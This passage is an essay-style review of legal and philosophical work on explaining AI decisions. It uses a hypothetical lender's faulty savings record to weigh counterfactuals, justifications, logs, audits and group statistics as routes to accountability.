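*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares the needs of several fields of European and German law to work out which explanation methods suit each. It uses a list of 17 properties, including correctness (its term for faithfulness), completeness, size and whether someone can store the explanation for later. The paper finds that each field needs a different combination of properties, and that current methods don't fully provide any of these combinations. The methods are weakest on correctness and reliable estimates of confidence.

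Their comparison includes a duty that discussions of AI law often overlook. Under a 2011 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, company directors who rely on outside experts must check the advice for plausibility or risk liability for the company's losses. Fresz and colleagues apply the same rule to directors who rely on an AI system. They think these directors need an explanation, because the check means looking for wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions in the advice itself, which a director can't do with only a prediction. Some legal scholars think directors don't need one, because they can compare the advice with their own market knowledge.

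A director in this position needs an explanation that a layperson can follow, an estimate of how confident the model is, and a stored copy in case of a lawsuit. A refused applicant needs much the same information, but privacy limits what the lender can provide. For example, the lender shouldn't explain a refusal by showing the files of similar customers who defaulted. Product safety and product liability law, by contrast, concern the behaviour of the whole model rather than a single decision.

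Fresz and colleagues doubted that counterfactuals alone would satisfy the GDPR, because a counterfactual reveals little about how the company made the decision. They wanted companies to combine several types of explanation. The later *CK* judgment is more favourable to counterfactuals than they expected. But it also requires that people understand which of their data the company used. This requirement supports part of their objection, as the missing payment record in applicant 2's letter illustrates.

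They also declined to specify how a company should prove that an explanation has the required properties, because the available tests can contradict one another. A lender can learn from their mapping that its explanations must be correct, but not whether to measure correctness by sufficiency, comprehensiveness or infidelity.

Sovrano and colleagues scored ten explanation methods for compliance with the AI Act. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, starting with estimates from ChatGPT and revising all of them after reading the literature. A legal expert on the team decided which properties each article requires. For Article 86, these were faithfulness, robustness (whether explanations stay stable and resist manipulation) and simplicity. The overall score is the average of the three.

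| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (if-then rules derived with SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (several counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

*Scores for Article 86, calculated from the published ratings and weights.*

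SHAP also came first for Articles 11, 13 and 14. Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores only compare the methods with one another and don't prove compliance. They found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 left the rankings the same, but they didn't vary the ratings, which are the weaker part of the calculation.

SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness is hard to reconcile with other evidence. The score assumes exact Shapley values, which lenders can rarely compute for large models. Even exact values support only some claims about a model, as applicant 1's 0.3 for savings shows. Whether SHAP deserves a perfect score depends on which claim a "clear and meaningful" explanation makes, and Article 86 does not specify this.

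The comparison with counterfactuals depends on a single rating. DiCE received 1 out of 5 for stability because its search can return different counterfactuals on each run. If it had received a 4, as SHAP did, its robustness would rise to 0.80 and its overall score would equal SHAP's. For the lending model, instability isn't a problem, because the lender can check all eight combinations of features and list every change that would have led to approval.

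## Whether explanations make anyone accountable

Many people who support a duty to explain want lenders, employers and public agencies to answer for the decisions their models make, not just explain them. But a lender could send applicants every explanation the law requires without ever having to correct a mistake.

### Accountability as a relationship

The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and sometimes a body other than the forum imposes them. Ombudsmen can often only expose a problem and suggest a remedy, but parliament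 can then put pressure on the minister responsible.

Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only providing information. Transparency isn't enough, since an organisation can publish a great deal that no forum examines. By this definition, a refusal letter does not make the lender accountable to applicant 2, who can ask questions but can't make the lender do anything. A court or data protection authority can, but it may not hear of the refusal unless the applicant complains.

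*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party, with courts often settling disputes about harm. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), supporters of Bovens's definition consider explainability necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

### From explanation to correction

*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) divides a challenge to an AI decision into steps, from learning about the decision to getting a ruling. An explanation helps more with some steps than with others.

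Suppose the lender's file on applicant 2 wrongly lists savings of 0. The applicant has large savings in a joint account, but the lender's software credits joint accounts only to the first-named holder. With the correct record, the model would have given a score of 0.9 and approved the loan.

| Step | What applicant 2 needs | What an explanation contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the decision | Notice of the refusal | Little, because a bare notice is enough |
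| Understand it | The rule and the facts behind the refusal | A lot, if it is faithful and clear |
| Find the error | The value recorded for savings | Nothing, unless it mentions savings |
| Argue | Proof of the savings and a reason why they count | An indication of which facts are worth disputing |
| Obtain a ruling | Somebody with the power to change the decision | Nothing |

Diakopoulos cites a 2026 study by Pi and colleagues of dozens of cases, in which organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, withheld information or delayed. A clear explanation doesn't prevent organisations from doing any of this. Diakopoulos thinks systems should support collective challenges as well as individual ones, because groups of affected people can pool information and keep up the pressure for longer than individuals can.

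### Justification, recourse and contestability

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) argue that an explanation may serve one purpose well and another badly. Justification, as they use the term, concerns whether an organisation should use a model, which depends on how reliable and fair the model is across everyone it affects. Recourse is information that lets a person get a better decision in future. Contestability is having enough information to demand that the organisation revoke a past decision.

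"Enough" could mean enough to start a review or enough to overturn the decision. Huang and Grote choose the lower standard, so applicant 2 would only have to show a serious possibility of error. Even that may be difficult, because the applicant has to find an error that the lender may not want found.

The lender could write, "With a steady income, you would have been approved." This is faithful to the model and useful for recourse, since applicant 2 knows what to aim for. But it doesn't reveal that the lender recorded the savings wrongly. The applicant might spend a year looking for a permanent job to qualify for a loan that the lender should already have approved. The model's other counterfactual, "With large savings, you would have been approved", would expose the error. If the lender sends only one of the two, chosen at random, applicant 2 has an even chance of discovering the mistake.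 With hundreds of features, the chance could be far smaller.

Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. They recommend that the bank ask applicants to confirm their records, then run the model again if anything changes. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also lists the data used in a decision as a separate type of explanation. For applicant 2, a copy of three recorded values would be more useful than any attribution.

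Counterfactuals are better at showing that a decision depended on something it shouldn't have. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough to start a review, although it is useless for recourse because applicants can't change their race. The relevant counterfactual doesn't have to involve the smallest change. If one more year of experience would also have secured the interview, the applicant still has a complaint about race.

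Finding such a counterfactual can take many attempts. Huang and Grote point out that changing only an applicant's race or only their sex might make no difference, while changing both would. Two yes-or-no traits give three combinations of changes to check, and ten give 1,023.

A counterfactual explanation is sometimes only a starting point. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in the US and got none of them after scoring badly on personality tests. The explanation "With a better test score, you would have got an interview" would not have established discrimination. Behm also had to connect the score with his bipolar disorder and show that the disorder didn't affect his work.

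In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital model predicts that a vegan has a high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable for most vegans, who may get too little iron. But this man has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. He can use this counterfactual to argue that the model is wrong about him, but only if he knows enough medicine to see why.

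### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. Applicant 2 could ask what would have happened with large savings, learn that the lender would have approved the loan, and realise that the record must be wrong. This also makes it harder for a lender to hide a problem by choosing which counterfactual to send.

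The limit on queries is necessary because people could otherwise use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information. Seven queries, together with the original refusal, would reveal every decision the lending model can make. But someone with only a few queries may waste them. Huang and Grote compare this person to a patient with headaches who doesn't know which details of their life are relevant. A doctor knows what to ask, and Huang and Grote suggest that case workers could similarly help people who want to contest a decision choose their queries.

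Case workers cost money, and people who know how the model works could game it, especially if they are already well off. Showing applicants their files is a cheaper and more direct way to find wrong records than querying the model, since applicants can point out any errors they recognise. Queries seem more valuable when the data are right but the rule may be wrong.

### When the lender and the applicant want different things

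In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, where the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposed interests. For example, a bank that refuses a loan has no incentive to give the applicant grounds for a complaint.

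Since several sound explanations of the same decision can conflict, the bank can choose one that suits it. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features. If the bank had already received complaints about joint accounts, it could send applicant 2 the counterfactual about income, which is true, and never mention savings.

Recipients may also learn less from an explanation than they think. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same classifier on random labels. The SHAP explanations for the two versions were hard to tell apart, so a patient could not have used them to judge whether the model had learned anything.

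Having an outside examiner check the explanations doesn't solve the problem. The examiner has to be able to run the model to find out whether an explanation matches it, and Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can do that should ignore the explanations and test the model for discrimination directly. If society is unwilling to give companies this much discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no solution except to forbid black boxes and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models. They say they know of no research on how well interpretable models work in adversarial settings.

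The argument gives a convincing reason not to rely on a lender's own explanations to detect discrimination. It is a weaker reason to abolish them, because applicants usually can't run the model and an examiner may never look at their case. A lender's freedom to choose an explanation also has limits, since an authority can catch a false one by running the model. The law could limit it further by requiring the lender to report the recorded data, or several counterfactuals instead of one.

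### Technical explanation and legal justification

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that even an honest technical explanation may be of little use to a consumer. A lender might tell someone refused credit that income has a weight of 50% across all applications, when credit history decided their case. The lender has formally complied, but the consumer can't act on the information. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction" and thinks disclosing the source code and all the weights wouldn't help either.

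Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to give reasons that follow from the facts and the law, but doesn't have to describe which neurons fired during the trial. Polish judges often rely on expert witnesses, but they can't justify a ruling merely by reporting an expert's conclusion. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard by setting out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them to the decision. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise hold that people need to know the rationale for a decision, not only how the system works, to contest it.

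For applicant 2, a justification might read, "We lend only to people with a steady income or large savings, because they are more likely to repay. Our records show that you have neither." The applicant could dispute the policy, the reason for it or the facts, and would notice that the record was wrong. This justification is clearly better than the counterfactual about income.

But a justification can be persuasive and still conceal the real cause of a decision. If a different model had refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, the lender could have written the same letter, which would have been plausible but unfaithful. A court of appeal can overturn a judge's ruling if the stated reasons don't support it, whatever the judge was thinking. A lender's justification would need a similar review, in which the refusal stands only if the stated reasons are true and sufficient. To detect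 discrimination, somebody would also have to compare the justification with the model, because a lender may have a good reason available and still have acted on a bad one.

Górski's evidence that technical explanations confuse people comes largely from lawyers who saw the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. Ordinary borrowers may not understand these explanations any better, but that would need to be tested separately.

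### Why people may still need explanations

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) gives the main philosophical defence of such a right. She argues that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes influencing the rules they live under, planning around them, and getting mistakes corrected. This interest matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as the welfare system or the credit market. In 2009, the Washington, D.C. school system introduced a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire, and teachers could find nobody to explain the results.

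A critic could reply that people need only evidence that something is wrong. Behm never received an explanation, but a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result on the personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. But Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position would not have recognised the score as a reason to complain. They would also need to know why the employer considered the test relevant, so that they could question that reason.

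Vredenburgh thinks organisations should describe their rules in general terms, give the reasons for them, and provide free expert help in using this information. She doesn't think people need a detailed account of each decision. In one of her examples, the Australian government looked for welfare overpayments by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $24,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $2,000 every month, and could receive a debt notice for benefits they were entitled to. Once the method became public, people could correct such mistakes without an explanation of their own notice.

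The duty to give reasons may also prevent bad decisions. Bovens notes that accountability involves anticipating and preventing problems as well as judging them afterwards, and US lawmakers hoped that adverse action notices would discourage discrimination. A loan officer who has to write down a reason may hesitate to use a bad one. The people who build and approve a model may hesitate too, if they expect someone to compare their stated reasons with the model's behaviour. The deterrent is probably weak where nobody checks, because the lender can then give any plausible reason without risk.

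Vredenburgh accepts that explanations are useless without an appeals process, but people can make little use of that process if they don't know whether they have grounds to appeal.

### The double-standard objection

Critics object that a right to explanation holds AI to a higher standard than people, because a human loan officer may not know why one application seemed riskier than another. According to a summary by the MINT research group, Karlan and Kugelberg argue in a 2025 paper that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Huang and Grote discuss other critics, who would rather have independent institutions certify models as safe, as they do medicines, or assess models by their effects on society.

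Vredenburgh replies that the same right should apply to human institutions, which can be just as opaque. Many institutions already have to give reasons. US lenders must explain human decisions too, and under UK guidance employers should keep records of their reasons for disciplining staff. She adds that explanations of algorithms can be cheaper to produce.

Scale is another reason to expect more of a model. As Bordt and colleagues point out, a hidden bias in a system that decides tens of thousands of university applications has a much larger effect than one person's bias. A lender can also rerun its model with one fact changed, but can't reliably find out what a loan officer would have decided in the same situation. Requiring that test holds the model to a higher standard than the officer, but the lender can meet it with fairly little effort.

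The objection is stronger against demands for a complete account of a model's internal workings, since no person could give one either. Applicant 2 needs only the rule, the recorded facts and someone to appeal to, all of which a lender could provide for human decisions too. Independent certification would also help, but a certified model can still receive the wrong data about one person.

### Who holds the evidence?

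The organisation that owes an explanation may be unable to provide a true one. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes AI decisions as chains of models, data sources, business rules and human actions, often controlled by different companies. A company's logs may include an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the thresholds or the documents the system retrieved. Górski adds that trade secrets and poor communication can keep each company from knowing how the others' parts work.

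Suppose the lender refuses applicant 2 in June. In September, an outside supplier corrects the software that reads bank statements, and in October the applicant complains. The lender runs the application again and gets a score of 0.9. If it kept only the June score and decision, it can't tell whether the software was wrong in June or the applicant's savings grew over the summer. The supplier may know, but it may have no duty to explain the refusal to the applicant.

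Hospitals have a related problem. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody has clearly assigned the work of validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system. The law still applies, but the people who should act may each assume that someone else will. A lender could reduce this risk by contractually requiring suppliers to keep old versions of their systems and the data behind each result.

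### Logs, audits and group statistics

Other kinds of evidence can reveal problems that an individual explanation can't. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the lender, and 700 of each have a steady income or large savings. Because of the joint-account fault, the software misses the large savings of 150 women who have no steady income, so the lender approves 700 men but only 550 women.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
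|---|---|---|
| Letter to one refused woman | A steady income would have led to approval | That anything is wrong |
| Log of her application | The software read a joint account and recorded no savings | Whether this happened to others |
| Tests of the formula | It gives equal scores for equal inputs | That some inputs are wrong |
| Test applications with joint accounts | Second-named holders get no credit for their savings | How many real applicants this affected |
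| Approval rates by sex | The lender approves fewer women | The cause |

In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues distinguish records from a system, such as logs of its inputs and outputs, from records about it, such as risk assessments and staff manuals. An investigator can compare the two to see whether the system worked as the lender intended. Logs can establish what happened in a particular case, while an explanation generated months later may not. But logs also contain personal information about applicants and staff, and managers could use them for surveillance. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found that record-keeping was widespread but that some employees resisted it.

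An audit lets an examiner choose the questions. Bordt and colleagues stress that the examiner should design the tests and use independent data, because the company has no interest in looking for its own discrimination. They recommend querying the decision function, but in this example the formula works correctly and doesn't use the applicant's sex. The examiner would find the fault only by testing the whole process, from the bank statements onward.

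Group statistics can expose a pattern that no single applicant could see. Vredenburgh describes how US discrimination law uses them to decide when an employer must justify its hiring practices. One rule of thumb treats a group's hiring rate as suspicious if it is 80% or less of the highest group's rate. The lender's approval rate for women is 79% of its rate for men. The hiring rule doesn't apply to loans, but the lender could use the same threshold to decide when to investigate.

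A difference in approval rates doesn't prove error, because the groups' finances might differ. Error rates would be more informative, but the lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. It can still count errors in the data by checking a random sample of refused applications against the original bank statements. In this example, a third of the 450 refused women would have a wrong record, and none of the 300 refused men would.

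However, statistics can't settle an individual case. Huang and Grote point out that a model can treat one person unfairly even if it performs equally well for every group. A gap between groups also doesn't show that it harmed every member, and 300 of the refused women had neither a steady income nor large savings. To correct the other 150 decisions, a regulator would need the logs to identify the women and the authority to make the lender reconsider their applications.
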